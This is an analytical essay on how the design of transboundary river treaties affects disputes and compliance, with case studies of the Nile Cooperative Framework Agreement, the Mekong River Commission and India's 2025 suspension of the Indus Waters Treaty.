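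Pairs with more features had fewer disputes. In the model, each feature reduces the natural logarithm of the odds of a dispute by 0.173, so four features cut the odds in half (*e*^−0.692 = 0.50). Tir and Stinnett report a 71% fall in the probability of a dispute, but their coefficient cannot produce a fall that large. Their second calculation, for states with a typical supply of water, gives 50%.

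The number of treaties that a pair of states had signed made no detectable difference to the likelihood of a dispute, but a dispute was 40% more likely when the drier state had very little water than when it had plenty. Tir and Stinnett also report that institutions help most where water is scarcest, with four institutional features reducing disputes by 56% under severe scarcity and by 37% where water was abundant. This difference could easily be due to chance, because the estimate behind it is smaller than its standard error.

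Their data cover military disputes of every kind because the records don't identify which ones were over water. They reason that quarrels over a river can spoil relations in general. That is plausible, but it would be surprising if river gauges and commissions could halve all military disputes between neighbours. Some of the difference probably arises because states that get on well write more elaborate treaties.

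The study also covers only disputes between signatories, so it does not measure what happens to states outside the treaty. A treaty that keeps two states at peace while they take a third state's water would count as a success.

Mitchell and Zawahri (2015), in *The effectiveness of treaty design in addressing water disputes*, looked at the clauses separately. They matched diplomatic disagreements over particular rivers, coded by the Issue Correlates of War project, with the contents of the treaties to which both states belonged.

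| Feature | What Mitchell and Zawahri found |
|---|---|
| Information exchange | Fewer disagreements became militarized, and negotiations were more likely to resolve them |
| Enforcement | The same two benefits, along with more attempts at settlement by third parties and better compliance with the agreements reached |
| Monitoring | Not among the features they found most effective |
| Dispute settlement | Not among the features they found most effective |
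| River commission | More militarized disputes and less openness to third parties, but more agreements when the states negotiated peacefully |

The two studies differ most on commissions. Tir and Stinnett give a commission the same weight as any other feature in a treaty's score, whereas Mitchell and Zawahri found that members of river organizations were more likely to have militarized disputes. An overall score can hide a feature that does nothing or does harm. But states may create commissions mainly on rivers where they expect trouble.

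If 7% of 315 treaties have an enforcement clause, the result for enforcement rests on only about 22 treaties, and they may be unusual in other ways. Tir and Stinnett suggest that such clauses might work because a state that punishes a cheat under rules both have accepted looks more legitimate than one that retaliates on its own, so its action is less likely to provoke further retaliation.

Dinar, Katz and colleagues (2015), in *Climate Change, Conflict, and Cooperation*, measured cooperation as well as conflict in their study of treaties on rivers whose flow varies. Pairs of states whose treaties contained more institutional mechanisms cooperated more. Some mechanisms seemed to matter more than others, which supports Mitchell and Zawahri's decision to examine clauses one at a time.

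Statistics cannot easily show how a clause works once a dispute has begun. In *The Effectiveness of Joint Basin Institutions in Managing International Water Disputes*, Zawahri, Schmeier and McCracken (2025) compared the Joint Water Committee on the Euphrates and Tigris, the Mekong River Commission and the Permanent Indus Commission. They concluded that data exchange, advance notification of projects and procedures for resolving conflict all matter, but at different stages of a dispute. For example, notification can prevent a surprise but can't settle an argument about a dam that a state is determined to build. This finding can help explain why researchers who average over every stage get mixed results, though three institutions are too few to show how often such clauses succeed.

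### Whether compliance is good news

States seem to keep most of their treaties, but scholars have long disagreed about what to conclude from this. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments generally intend to comply, and usually fail because the treaty is vague, they lack the money or skill to carry it out, or conditions have changed. They therefore recommended clarifying the rules, sharing information and helping struggling states, and thought sanctions were seldom needed.

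River treaties provide examples of such failures. Tir and Stinnett cite research on the 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan, whose negotiators left the water clauses vague to make them easier to accept at home. Because the clauses were vague, the two states later disagreed over what each owed. In 1999 a drought left Israel less able to deliver the water it had promised. Both problems can arise without any intention to cheat, and a commission that interpreted the treaty or planned for dry years might have helped more than a penalty.

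George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states will comply without the threat of punishment if they have promised only what they would have done anyway. A high rate of compliance may therefore show that most treaties are shallow, like the fishing treaty whose cap was higher than its members' catches. Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement because their members have more to gain by cheating.

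Few river treaties have enforcement clauses, and both sides can cite this as evidence. Chayes and Chayes could say that states manage well without such clauses, and Downs and colleagues could say that the treaties demand too little to need them. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to study treaties that demand a lot. Mitchell and Zawahri's results offer some support to each side. Their finding on information exchange fits Chayes and Chayes's view, since better information prevents misunderstandings, while their finding that enforcement clauses are associated with better compliance fits the view of Downs and colleagues. But they measured compliance with the agreements that states reached over particular river disputes, rather than with the original treaties.

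Downs and colleagues' argument is one case of a *selection problem*. States choose which treaties to sign and what to put in them, so states with strong treaties differ from those with weak ones in ways that also affect how they behave.

Suppose that friendly neighbours have a military dispute once in 50 years and hostile neighbours once in 10, whatever their treaties contain. Eight friendly pairs and two hostile pairs sign strong treaties, and two friendly pairs and eight hostile pairs sign weak ones. Pairs with strong treaties will have disputes in 3.6% of years and pairs with weak treaties in 8.4%. The strong treaties will seem to reduce disputes by 57%, even though they have no effect.

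Selection can also make a useful clause look harmful. Suppose instead that eight hostile pairs and two friendly ones set up river commissions, eight friendly pairs and two hostile ones do not, and a commission halves the risk of a dispute. Pairs with commissions will then have disputes in 4.2% of years, and pairs without them in 3.6%. This may explain the poor record of commissions in Mitchell and Zawahri's study.

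### How the river studies deal with selection

To address the problem, Tir and Stinnett cite earlier research, some of it their own, which found that pairs of states with a history of conflict were no less likely to sign river treaties or to include institutions in them. They add that states tend to build institutions where cooperation is difficult, for instance where water is scarce, which would make institutions look less effective than they are. They also modeled the design of treaties and the start of conflicts together, and the effect of institutions remained.

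The later work by Dinar and colleagues lends some support to the second reply. They used recorded events between states sharing a river to estimate how difficult it would be for them to reach an agreement, and found that treaties had more institutional features where agreement was harder. But past disputes reflect only part of what makes neighbours trust each other. Two governments that expect good relations in future may be readier to let inspectors in, and a count of earlier disputes would not show that expectation. The joint models are also only as reliable as their assumptions about which factors affect a treaty's design without directly affecting conflict.

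Mitchell and Zawahri reduce the problem by comparing only states that already disagreed over a river. These states can still differ in how hostile they are to each other, and those that accept an enforcement clause may be the ones that already meant to comply.

Zawahri and colleagues ask instead whether the number of negotiating states shapes a treaty's contents. They treat that number as the result of outside events, such as a change in regional politics. But they also argue that states choose to negotiate in pairs when the subject creates strong temptations to cheat. If so, a treaty's subject determines the number of members at least as much as the reverse. Their figures therefore show how treaty type and membership are correlated, but not what would happen if two states dividing a river invited a third.

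The most convincing test would compare treaties that differed in strength for reasons unrelated to relations between the states. Even without such a test, the evidence that information exchange helps is fairly persuasive, because there is a clear reason to expect it to help and the findings of different studies are consistent with that. The evidence on enforcement is more tentative, and the evidence on commissions does not show whether they help, do harm or make no difference.

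### Treaties on other subjects

Studies of other treaties suggest which of these patterns are specific to river treaties. Thomas Bernauer, Anna Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) examined more than 200 global environmental treaties in *Is There a "Depth versus Participation" Dilemma in International Cooperation?* Fewer states joined treaties with more specific obligations, but clauses on monitoring and enforcement did not appear to deter states. More states joined treaties that offered assistance or a way to settle disputes.

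This resembles the pattern on rivers, where larger groups seldom commit to precise quantities of water. It also suggests that negotiators who need more members should offer help with costs before they consider weakening monitoring. A side payment to a poor riparian state may cost the others less than a vague treaty would. However, the same selection problem applies here, since governments may accept strong enforcement clauses most readily in treaties that require little of them.

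Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties in many fields and gave their conclusion in the title, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. The exceptions were treaties on trade and finance. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed able to make other treaties more effective. This finding agrees with Mitchell and Zawahri's results and supports Downs and colleagues over Chayes and Chayes.

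Trade treaties may also be easier to enforce because a government can raise tariffs against one country that breaks its promise and keep trading freely with the rest. On a river, only a state upstream can retaliate by withholding water. Adding an enforcement clause to a river treaty would not by itself give the weaker side a penalty it could impose.

Hoffman and colleagues came closer to measuring effectiveness than most of the river studies do, because they judged treaties by whether they achieved their aims. Peace between two governments doesn't show that a river is cleaner or that each state receives its share of the water. There is some evidence of such results on the Danube. *Harnessing the Benefits of Water Cooperation in an Increasingly Complex World*, a New Security Beat article by Susanne Schmeier, Melissa McCracken and Aaron Wolf, credits cooperation there with more than 900 new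 or improved wastewater treatment plants and a 50% fall in organic pollution. But many Danube states also had to treat their sewage under European Union law, so the river agreement doesn't account for all of the improvement.

### Fewer new agreements since 2020

Most of these datasets end before 2010, and governments have since become less willing to sign river treaties. Schmeier, McCracken and Wolf, writing in 2025 or later, report that states have signed only ten agreements on shared watercourses since 2020 and created only two new basin organizations, both in southern Africa. That is at most two agreements a year, compared with about six a year among the 392 treaties that Zawahri and colleagues collected, although the two counts may not follow the same rules.

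Some existing bodies have also lost support. Kyrgyzstan froze its membership of the International Fund for the Aral Sea in 2016, and Guinea briefly left the organization that manages the Senegal River in 2023. In March 2025 the United States paused talks with Canada on renewing their arrangements for the Columbia River. The members of the authority for Lake Kivu and the Ruzizi River, created in 2014, never ratified its founding agreement and have given it neither money nor staff.

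Schmeier, McCracken and Wolf blame the slowdown in new agreements on growing nationalism and on political leaders who do not see how they benefit from cooperation. A less worrying explanation is that many of the rivers where agreement was easy already have treaties. That could explain the shortage of new agreements, but not why members are withdrawing from old ones.

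## The Nile, the Mekong and the Indus

Case histories can show how an agreement affects the states outside it and how those states respond, which treaty datasets mostly leave out. On the Nile, two groups of states each have a treaty that the other group rejects. On the Mekong, the most powerful state has never joined the agreement there. The Indus treaty covers two of the four states in its basin. Scholars often cited it as proof that hostile neighbours can share a river, until one of the two suspended it in 2025.

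### How two states divided the Nile

Egypt's claim to most of the Nile is older than the 1959 treaty. In 1929 Britain, acting for Sudan and its other colonies in the region, accepted Egypt's right to 48 billion cubic metres a year and a veto over upstream projects, as allAfrica's *135 Years of Disputes Over the Nile* recounts. Sudan rejected this arrangement when it became independent in 1956. Egypt then needed a new one, because the World Bank would not finance the Aswan High Dam without an agreement on the water. The 1959 treaty split the whole flow, giving 55.5 billion cubic metres to Egypt and 18.5 billion to Sudan, although the Ethiopian highlands supply about 85% of it. Ethiopia protested that nobody had consulted it.

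The two governments did foresee claims from upstream. In the treaty, they promised to agree on a common position before answering any such claim, and to deduct any water they conceded equally from their own shares. This is probably what Sudan had in mind when it told the World Bank that the treaty provided for other riparians, although those states would still have to ask the two governments for water.

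The treaty has held between its members, partly because compliance has required so little of them. Elhout, Ayub and Yusoff (2026), in *How South Sudan's accession to the CFA will impact its water obligations*, cite research that Sudan has been unable to use more than 12 billion cubic metres of its share. Most of the rest presumably flows on to Egypt, so Egypt has no reason to object. The two states' joint technical commission has lasted more than six decades. According to Sada El-Balad's *مصر والسودان توقعان مذكرة تفاهم لتنفيذ مشروعات تنموية في مجال الموارد المائية* (2026), they signed a memorandum in November 2026 on repairing Sudan's war-damaged waterworks, and it is based on the 1959 treaty.

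### The wording of Article 14(b)

In 1999 the water ministers of ten Nile countries, including Egypt and Sudan, launched the Nile Basin Initiative, a forum with a mandate to negotiate a treaty for the whole basin. By 2007 the text of this treaty, the Cooperative Framework Agreement (CFA), was complete except for Article 14(b), on water security. The upstream states wanted each country to promise not to "significantly affect" another's water security. Egypt and Sudan proposed a promise not to "adversely affect" either the water security or the "current uses and rights" of any other state, as Darwisheh reports in *The Nile Cooperative Framework Agreement* (2024).

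The two wordings would have different effects in practice. The river carries about 84 billion cubic metres a year, of which 10 billion evaporates and Egypt and Sudan claim the rest. Suppose Ethiopia irrigates new farmland with one billion cubic metres, or 1.2% of the flow. Under the upstream wording, Egypt would have to show that the loss was significant. Under Egypt's wording, Ethiopia would be in breach at once, because all the water that doesn't evaporate is already claimed. The word "rights" would also protect the 6.5 billion cubic metres that Sudan may take under the 1959 treaty but doesn't use. An upstream state that signed Egypt's version would in effect accept the 1959 treaty, which excluded it.

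The negotiators also disagreed about procedure. Egypt wanted upstream states to notify it of planned projects and amendments to require consensus. The upstream states preferred to amend by majority, and refused to settle a notification procedure until the members had redistributed the water. Elhout, Ayub and Yusoff call that condition arbitrary, since nothing would stop a state from building in the meantime. But it is awkward to accept a duty to notify a neighbour that claims the entire river, because that neighbour can object to every project.

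Egypt's best argument is that it needs the river more. It relies on the Nile for 98% of its renewable water, as Darwisheh notes, while Ethiopia has plentiful rain. Each side picks the measure that suits it. Egypt's share is about two-thirds of the river's flow, but its water minister prefers to compare it with all the water in the basin, which he estimates at two trillion cubic metres. *Egypt-Sudan sign agreement to defend water security* (Egypt Independent, 2026) reports that Egypt receives 2.7% of that total. Much of the basin's rain never reaches a river, so nobody can send it to Egypt, but it waters crops upstream and so affects how much each country needs the river.

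### Six ratifications

After meetings in Kinshasa, Alexandria and Sharm El Sheikh failed, the upstream states opened the agreement for signature in May 2010. They moved the disputed Article 14(b) to an annex, for a future Nile River Basin Commission to settle within six months of its establishment. The agreement took 14 years to get the six ratifications it needed.

| State | Signed | Ratified or acceded |
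|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | May 2010 | June 2013 |
| Rwanda | May 2010 | August 2013 |
| Tanzania | May 2010 | March 2015 |
| Uganda | May 2010 | August 2019 |
| Burundi | February 2011 | October 2023 |
| South Sudan | Acceded without signing | August 2024 |
| Kenya | May 2010 | Still outside in February 2026 |

The agreement came into force on 13 October 2024, according to UNEP's *Agreement on the Nile River Basin Cooperative Framework*. Egypt, Sudan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea and Kenya are not parties to it. According to ABC News' *Nile basin nations say water-sharing accord has come into force*, Egypt and Sudan declined to sign, while Congo abstained.

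This minimum participation rule required a certain number of states to join, regardless of how much water each one uses. Six upstream countries could therefore satisfy it without either of the two main consumers. If the negotiators had required members to account for most of the river's water use, Egypt alone could have kept the agreement from taking effect.

South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, may belong to both camps. Elhout and colleagues argue that it inherited the 1959 treaty from Sudan, because under customary law agreements attached to a territory survive when it changes hands. They rely on the International Court of Justice's 1997 judgment about dams on the Danube, which applied this rule to a river treaty. South Sudan's government has denied inheriting the treaty. Its irrigation minister said that the people of the south could not speak for themselves when Sudan signed.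 Uganda or Tanzania might make the same complaint about the 1929 agreement.

If Elhout and colleagues are right, South Sudan has agreed to share the river equitably with its upstream partners but is also bound to Egypt and Sudan by a division of the water that leaves those partners nothing. They propose that Sudan give South Sudan part of its own 18.5 billion cubic metres. Sudan would lose fairly little, given how much it leaves unused, but this would not help Ethiopia.

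### Who may speak for the basin

Egypt and Sudan disputed the new agreement's standing as soon as it took effect. Their joint technical commission said a six-state commission based on an "incomplete" agreement "cannot represent the interests of the entire Nile Basin" (Garowe Online, *Nile Dispute Intensifies*). The two countries asked the others to return to the Nile Basin Initiative. In February 2026 Egypt's water minister called the initiative the only framework able to unite the basin and warned against "premature institutional steps" before everyone agreed (Sudans Post, *South Sudan pushes Egypt, Sudan to join Nile water sharing accord*, 2026).

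Egypt and Sudan are right that six states cannot bind the other five. They also have a grievance about the Nile Basin Initiative, a forum they helped to found. The agreement transfers all of the Initiative's rights, obligations and assets to the new commission, and Egypt and Sudan never agreed to hand it to a smaller group.

Egypt and Sudan's remedy of requiring consensus has a serious flaw, because it keeps the 1959 division in place for as long as those two states, which gain from it, withhold their agreement. Buchanan and Keohane's objection to universal consent is especially strong here. Egypt and Sudan's argument that six states cannot speak for the basin also counts against the 1959 treaty itself, which is an agreement between only two.

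Ethiopia is open to a similar charge, because it objected to a treaty made without it and now promotes one without Egypt and Sudan, the two states that depend most on the river. But the 1959 treaty allocated the river's entire flow and left nothing for other states, while the CFA sets no shares and its members keep asking Egypt and Sudan to join. Egypt sees the lack of fixed shares as the danger, because a principle of equitable use could one day justify giving it less than the 55.5 billion cubic metres it was allotted in 1959.

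The new commission has barely begun its work. FAO's *Announcement by the Nile Basin States of the Entry Into Force* lists the commission's duties, which include implementing the agreement and providing a forum for water disputes. In August 2026, Ethiopia's water minister said that Egyptian and Sudanese opposition was slowing the establishment of a permanent commission, according to a state news agency report carried by Ranked News (2026). A former water minister told the agency that there was "no obstacle" to going ahead without the two countries, according to allAfrica's *Nile Basin Cooperative Framework Agreement Will Be Implemented*. Both statements are official advocacy, and they are hard to reconcile.

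It is unclear how outsiders could slow a commission they have refused to join, but donor money may be part of the answer. Foreign donors have often sided with Egypt in wanting consensus, according to the Institute for Security Studies (ISS), an African research organization. In late 2024, ISS doubted that the commission could meet its six-month deadline on water use. It also pointed out that the dispute has become entangled with Ethiopia's search for a port and Egypt's military ties with Somalia, issues that a river commission cannot settle.

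### Ethiopia's dam

Ethiopia built the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile while the legal dispute continued. It began construction in 2011, when Egypt was preoccupied with the Arab Spring, and opened the dam in September 2025. The reservoir can hold about 1.2 times the Blue Nile's average annual flow at the site. Ethiopia paid for the dam itself, so nobody could use a lending condition to influence the project, like the one that had helped to force a bargain between Egypt and Sudan in the 1950s.

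Once its reservoir is full, a hydroelectric dam loses some water to evaporation but returns most of it to the river, so it affects the timing of the flow much more than the amount. The former Ethiopian minister could therefore be right that Egypt receives enough water with the dam running. Egypt could still have reason to worry about a long drought, when Ethiopia would have to choose between refilling its reservoir and releasing water. No binding rule covers that choice. Irrigation would be a greater threat to Egypt because it consumes water, and the former minister recommends that Ethiopia build irrigation schemes next.

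At a meeting on 2 November 2026, Egypt and Sudan again condemned Ethiopia's unilateral management of the dam and said they would defend their full rights under the 1959 treaty. They asked for prior notification, consultation and consensus. According to Egypt Independent, they also insisted the dam concerns only themselves and Ethiopia, and rejected Ethiopian attempts to involve other Nile states. They called for talks on the CFA to continue, according to The Rio Times' *Egypt and Sudan Press Ethiopia on Nile Dam* (2026).

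Egypt and Sudan want all eleven Nile states to agree on a commission but only themselves and Ethiopia to discuss Ethiopia's dam. Ethiopia wants more states to join the talks on the dam and would accept a commission without unanimous agreement. Each government's position on who should take part depends on how many allies it would have. Sudan sides with Egypt but has mixed interests, since the dam could reduce flooding in Khartoum and ease Sudan's electricity shortage.

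### The Mekong's four members and two dialogue partners

Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and Viet Nam signed the Mekong Agreement in April 1995 and set up the Mekong River Commission to carry it out. The other two states on the river, China, where it rises, and Myanmar, which has a short stretch of it along its border, did not sign. The four downstream countries had founded an earlier committee without them in 1957, with United Nations help, when the People's Republic of China had no seat at the UN. By 1995 China had already dammed the upper river, and membership would have obliged it to discuss further dams with its neighbours.

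China and Myanmar became *dialogue partners* of the commission in 1996. Unlike an ordinary outsider, a dialogue partner meets the members regularly. It can exchange data and expertise with them but decides for itself what to share, and it has no vote and none of a member's obligations. Under Article 39 of the agreement, either state could join fully if the four members consented and it accepted the same rights and duties.

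Those duties vary with the place and the season. A member that plans to use water from a tributary must notify the others. On the main river, it must notify them of wet-season uses within the basin and consult them before dry-season ones. A member may divert water out of the basin in the dry season only if all four agree. Members must also cooperate to maintain minimum flows in dry months and to protect the annual filling of the Tonle Sap, a Cambodian lake that grows when the swollen Mekong pushes water back up the river that drains it. The lake supports one of the world's most productive inland fisheries. China can alter these flows more than any member can, but it owes the members none of these duties.

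### Xayaburi

The consultation rule had its first full test in September 2010, when Laos, a member of the Mekong River Commission, submitted plans for the 1,285-megawatt Xayaburi dam, which would sell nearly all its power to Thailand. The six-month consultation that followed was the commission's first for a dam on the main river. Cambodia and Viet Nam feared that the dam would harm their fisheries and trap silt that sustains the Mekong delta.

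In April 2011 Laos told the other members that the consultation was complete, but they wanted it to continue, and Viet Nam proposed putting off all dams on the main stem of the lower Mekong for ten years. That December, ministers agreed that the effects needed more study. Laos held a ground-breaking ceremony in November 2012, and the dam began commercial operation in October 2019.

Whether Laos complied depends on how the agreement's consultation requirement is read. Consultation "aims at arriving at an agreement", but it gives no state a veto or a right to use water without regard to the others. Laos could argue that it had submitted the plans, listened for six months and made a decision. Its neighbours could argue that Laos was not aiming at agreement if it prepared the site while ministers were asking for more research. Both readings are defensible, and the commission has no court to choose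 between them. The governments had made the wording vague on purpose, after giving up the veto over projects on the main river that the four countries had accepted in 1975.

The consultation led Laos and the Thai developer to change the design to let more fish and sediment through, though how well the changes work is a separate question. France had similarly adjusted its plans for Lake Lanoux during talks with Spain. Thailand's role complicates the picture of a simple conflict between Laos and the other states, because its state electricity company agreed to buy the power in October 2011, while its government was still asking for more consultation.

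In 2023 Cambodia, this time as the state proposing a project, notified the commission of the Funan Techo canal, which would link the Mekong system to the sea. It classified the canal as a tributary project. Viet Nam asked for more information about the effects on the delta. Notification is enough for a tributary project, but Cambodia must consult first if the canal draws on the main river in the dry season. A state that classifies its own project therefore has considerable control over which duty applies. Cambodia broke ground in August 2024.

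### Upstream dams and the 2019 drought

China's dams store water in the wet season and release it in the dry season to generate electricity. The shift is clear at Chiang Saen, a gauge in northern Thailand just downstream of China. *Observed river discharge changes due to hydropower operations in the Upper Mekong Basin* (Räsänen et al., 2017) reports that flows there were more than double the average in March to May 2014 and 32–46% below it in July and August. The extra water in the dry season helps irrigators and keeps salt out of the delta, but the weaker flood harms fish and sends less water into the Tonle Sap.

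The dispute is mainly about drought. In 2019 the lower Mekong fell to record lows. Basist and Williams (2020), working for the company Eyes on Earth with American government funding, used satellite measurements of surface wetness to estimate how much water would have reached Chiang Saen without dams. They concluded that China had plenty of water that wet season and held much of it back. The Mekong River Commission's secretariat replied that a short, weak monsoon was the main cause of the drought and that more evidence was needed to blame the dams. Chinese researchers argued that the reservoirs relieve droughts by releasing stored water.

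These claims conflict less than they seem to, because China's share of the water shrinks downstream. Nearly all the water at Chiang Saen comes from China, but only about a sixth of the river's annual flow at its mouth does. If China held back a quarter of its water over a year, Chiang Saen would lose about a quarter of its flow and the delta only about 4%. China's dams could therefore cause much of a drop in the river in northern Thailand while poor rainfall caused most of the shortage in Cambodia and Viet Nam. The members' own dams on tributaries add to the effect, so China's dams are not responsible for all the lost floods.

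Better data would settle much of this. From 2002 China supplied water levels from two stations during the flood season, and in 2020 it agreed to do so all year. It has shared less about how it will operate its dams. In January 2021 it cut releases from the Jinghong dam by nearly half for work on power lines, and told the downstream states only after independent monitors had seen the river begin to fall. Because China is a dialogue partner and not a member, the members could only request such information, which a member would have been obliged to share.

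In March 2016 China launched its own forum, Lancang-Mekong Cooperation (Lancang is the river's Chinese name), with all five downstream states. Unlike the 1995 agreement, which has four members, the forum includes all six states on the river. It offers Chinese finance for projects well beyond water, but it imposes very few duties and has no limits on river use comparable to those in the agreement. The two institutions therefore illustrate the trade-off between participation and depth. The agreement's four members belong to both and seem to see no need to choose, though a government that borrows from China may hesitate to complain about Chinese dams.

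### The Indus treaty before 2025

India and Pakistan signed the Indus Waters Treaty in September 1960 after mediation by the World Bank. The treaty assigns each country particular rivers instead of a share of the total flow, so they don't have to recalculate shares in a dry year. India has the three eastern rivers, which carry about 41 billion cubic metres a year, and Pakistan has the three western ones, which carry about 166 billion, or 80% of the total. Afghanistan and China, the other two countries in the basin, had no part in the treaty.

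The western rivers reach Pakistan through territory that India controls, so the division depends on Indian restraint. India must "let flow" their waters, with exceptions for limited irrigation and for hydroelectric plants that store little. The treaty's annexes restrict the size of reservoirs and the position of gates to limit India's ability to hold back water and choose when to release it. A joint commission handles ordinary questions, a neutral expert decides technical ones, and a specially formed Court of Arbitration hears legal disputes.

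Pakistan has no similar hold over India. It lies downstream on the eastern rivers too, so it cannot withhold water if India breaks its promises. Yet the treaty stayed in operation through several wars. Ranjan's *India and Pakistan's water treaty was active for more than six decades* attributes this to both sides, especially upstream India, largely preferring to cooperate. India also gave up fairly little by showing restraint. It has built only about 1.2 billion cubic metres of storage on the western rivers, according to an expert quoted in Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance*, although the treaty permits 4.4 billion.

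India's commitment weakened before it ended. After an attack on an Indian army camp at Uri in 2016, its government began to link cooperation over water to terrorism. India and Pakistan were also arguing about the design of two Indian power plants, Kishanganga and Ratle. In 2022 the World Bank appointed both the neutral expert India wanted and a chairman for the Court of Arbitration Pakistan wanted. The Bank said that running both procedures at once posed "practical and legal challenges", as Khan recalls in *The river in between* (2026).

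### India's suspension and the court

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India said it would hold the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" gave up support for cross-border terrorism. Its foreign ministry later said India was no longer bound to perform any of its obligations under the treaty, as reported in NE Herald's *India rejects supplemental award by illegal court of arbitration*.

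India has changed how it runs its dams more than how much water it takes. Within days it closed gates at the Baglihar dam and began flushing silt from several reservoirs, a practice Pakistan had opposed for years. It also revived the Tulbul project, which it had shelved in 1987 after Pakistan objected. Outlook India's *India-Pakistan Water Row* concludes that India has gained more control over existing works but cannot divert the rivers. Himanshu Thakkar, the Hindustan Times expert, says India has used no additional water because it would first need reservoirs and canals that take years to build.

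India has repudiated the treaty but has not yet taken the water that the treaty reserves for Pakistan, so a study that measured compliance by volume alone would find no violation. India currently lacks the infrastructure to take the water, but it will have it if the construction now under way continues. The supply has already become less predictable for Pakistan, whose farmers need to know when water will arrive as well as how much, and Pakistan complains that India has stopped sharing flow data.

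The Court of Arbitration continued without India and issued a series of rulings. News reports often attribute these rulings to the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, but it only provides the secretariat. The Permanent Court's releases, including *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026), record the decisions up to May 2026.

| Date | What the court decided |
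|---|---|
| 6 July 2023 | It has authority to hear Pakistan's case |
| 27 June 2025 | India's suspension does not remove that authority |
| 8 August 2025 | India must let the western rivers flow, and exceptions for power plants are narrow |
| 15 May 2026 | India must base the storage it claims for a plant on realistic plans for running it |
| 31 August 2026 | The suspension has no legal effect, and India must pause parts of the Ratle dam |

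The last ruling, which ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* describes in detail, was unanimous. The court found nothing in the treaty that lets one side suspend it, and no rule of international law that lets a state do so by invoking its sovereignty. Since India had sent no arguments, the court looked for other grounds in its public statements. The judges reasoned that even if Pakistan had sponsored terrorism, that would not be a serious breach of a treaty about water, and they saw no evidence that terrorism had stopped India from building power plants. They also found that population growth, climate change and new energy needs were not a fundamental change of circumstances.

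They also concluded that India could not defend the suspension as a *countermeasure*, an otherwise unlawful act that a state may use to make another state stop breaking the law. Among other reasons, India had disabled the procedures for settling disputes and endangered the human rights of people who rely on the water.

This reasoning protects treaties from unrelated quarrels, which is valuable when neighbours quarrel as often as India and Pakistan do. It also explains why an Indian government might find the treaty hard to defend to voters. India must keep providing the treaty's benefits to a state that it accuses of sponsoring murder, and it cannot lawfully use the water to put pressure on that state.

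India replied that the World Bank had formed the court in breach of the treaty and that the court's decisions were therefore worthless. The Bank's doubts about parallel procedures give this objection some support. But after April 2025 India also stopped attending the neutral expert's meetings, the procedure it had preferred, which suggests that it now objects to the treaty as a whole.

No one can force India to comply with the award. Ranjan compares it with the 2016 decision against China's claims in the South China Sea, which China ignores and the Philippines uses to gather diplomatic support. Like the Philippines, Pakistan has sought diplomatic support, circulating a letter about the award at the UN Security Council. Under the court's order, India may not pour concrete for the upper part of the Ratle dam wall or for its power intake until 90 days after the neutral expert rules on the design,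 probably in July 2027. Whether India stops this work will be an early sign of how much the award matters.

Neither India nor Pakistan had changed its position by late November 2026. An Indian spokesman said on 20 November that there was "absolutely no change" in India's position, according to India.com's *'Absolutely no change'* (2026). Nhân Dân's *Pakistan đề nghị Ấn Độ thảo luận về Hiệp ước* reports that two days later a Pakistani minister visiting New Delhi said he would discuss the treaty if India formally invited him. India's home minister has said that India will never restore the treaty.

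### Afghanistan and China on the Indus

The states outside the Indus treaty have contributed little to its problems so far, but they may cause new ones. The Kabul River flows from Afghanistan into the Indus in Pakistan, and the two countries have no treaty on it. In 2021 India agreed to finance the Shahtoot dam near Kabul, but the plan stalled when the Taliban took power. In October 2025, after fighting with Pakistan, the Taliban government announced that it would build a dam on the Kunar, the Kabul's largest tributary. The Kunar rises in Pakistan and flows into Afghanistan before its water returns to Pakistan, so each country is upstream of the other on part of the route and has some means of retaliation. That may make a bargain between them easier to reach than one between India and Pakistan.

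The Indus and one of India's eastern rivers, the Sutlej, rise in Tibet. China has a hydroelectric dam near the source of the Indus, but this dry region contributes little of the river's water. The Chinese project that most alarms India is on the Brahmaputra, in a different basin. China matters here mainly because of the precedent India might set. If India establishes that an upstream state may suspend its duties for security reasons, it will find it harder to object when China, upstream of India, withholds data or water for reasons of its own.

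### Where the trouble came from

One way to compare the three rivers is to imagine each treaty with the missing states added. Adding China and Afghanistan to the Indus treaty would have changed almost nothing, because their signatures would not have prevented the attack at Pahalgam or India's response to it. The conflict was between existing members and arose over something other than water. The provisions that scholars usually recommend, such as a commission and several ways to settle disputes, helped sustain the treaty for decades but could not keep India in it once India wanted to leave.

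Exclusion did the most damage on the Nile. If Ethiopia had received a share in 1959, it would have had less to reject, and Egypt might now have a promise about water releases in a drought. Including the upstream states later did not repair the damage. Their talks with Egypt and Sudan failed in 2010 because those two countries would not give up what they had awarded themselves in 1959. By then Egypt had built its farms and cities around the water. A partial agreement that divides a resource makes its members owners, and the longer it lasts, the more they stand to lose by admitting other states.

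The Mekong agreement has had problems both with a non-member, China, and among its own four members. Because China has not joined, it does not owe the members the information and consultation they owe one another under the agreement. If it had joined, it would have had to discuss its dams with them, but experience with the Xayaburi dam suggests that consultation would have changed the design of the dams more than their number. The sharpest disputes over compliance have been among the four members, and these would have occurred whatever China did.

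The harm outsiders could do also varied, roughly with the share of the water they controlled. Ethiopia supplies about 85% of the Nile, China about a sixth of the Mekong, and the states outside the Indus treaty a small part of the Indus. Their ability to build dams mattered too. Ethiopia controlled the same share of the Nile in 1959 but could not afford a large dam, so Egypt and Sudan could ignore it for fifty years. They lost most of their chance to bargain from strength when Ethiopia became able to build one.

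## Fisheries and the ozone layer

Egypt had no effective way to penalize Ethiopia for building its dam, and the four Mekong members can only ask China for data. Members of some fisheries treaties and of the treaty that protects the ozone layer have had more power over outsiders, because fish and industrial chemicals are traded and members who are the main customers can refuse to buy them from outsiders.

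### How a vessel changes its rules

Every fishing vessel has a *flag state*, the country that registers it and whose laws apply on board. On the high seas, a regional treaty generally applies to a vessel only if its flag state is a member. An owner who finds a quota too small can therefore register the vessel in a non-member state and keep the same crew and fishing ground. This form of leakage is cheap because it doesn't require moving a factory.

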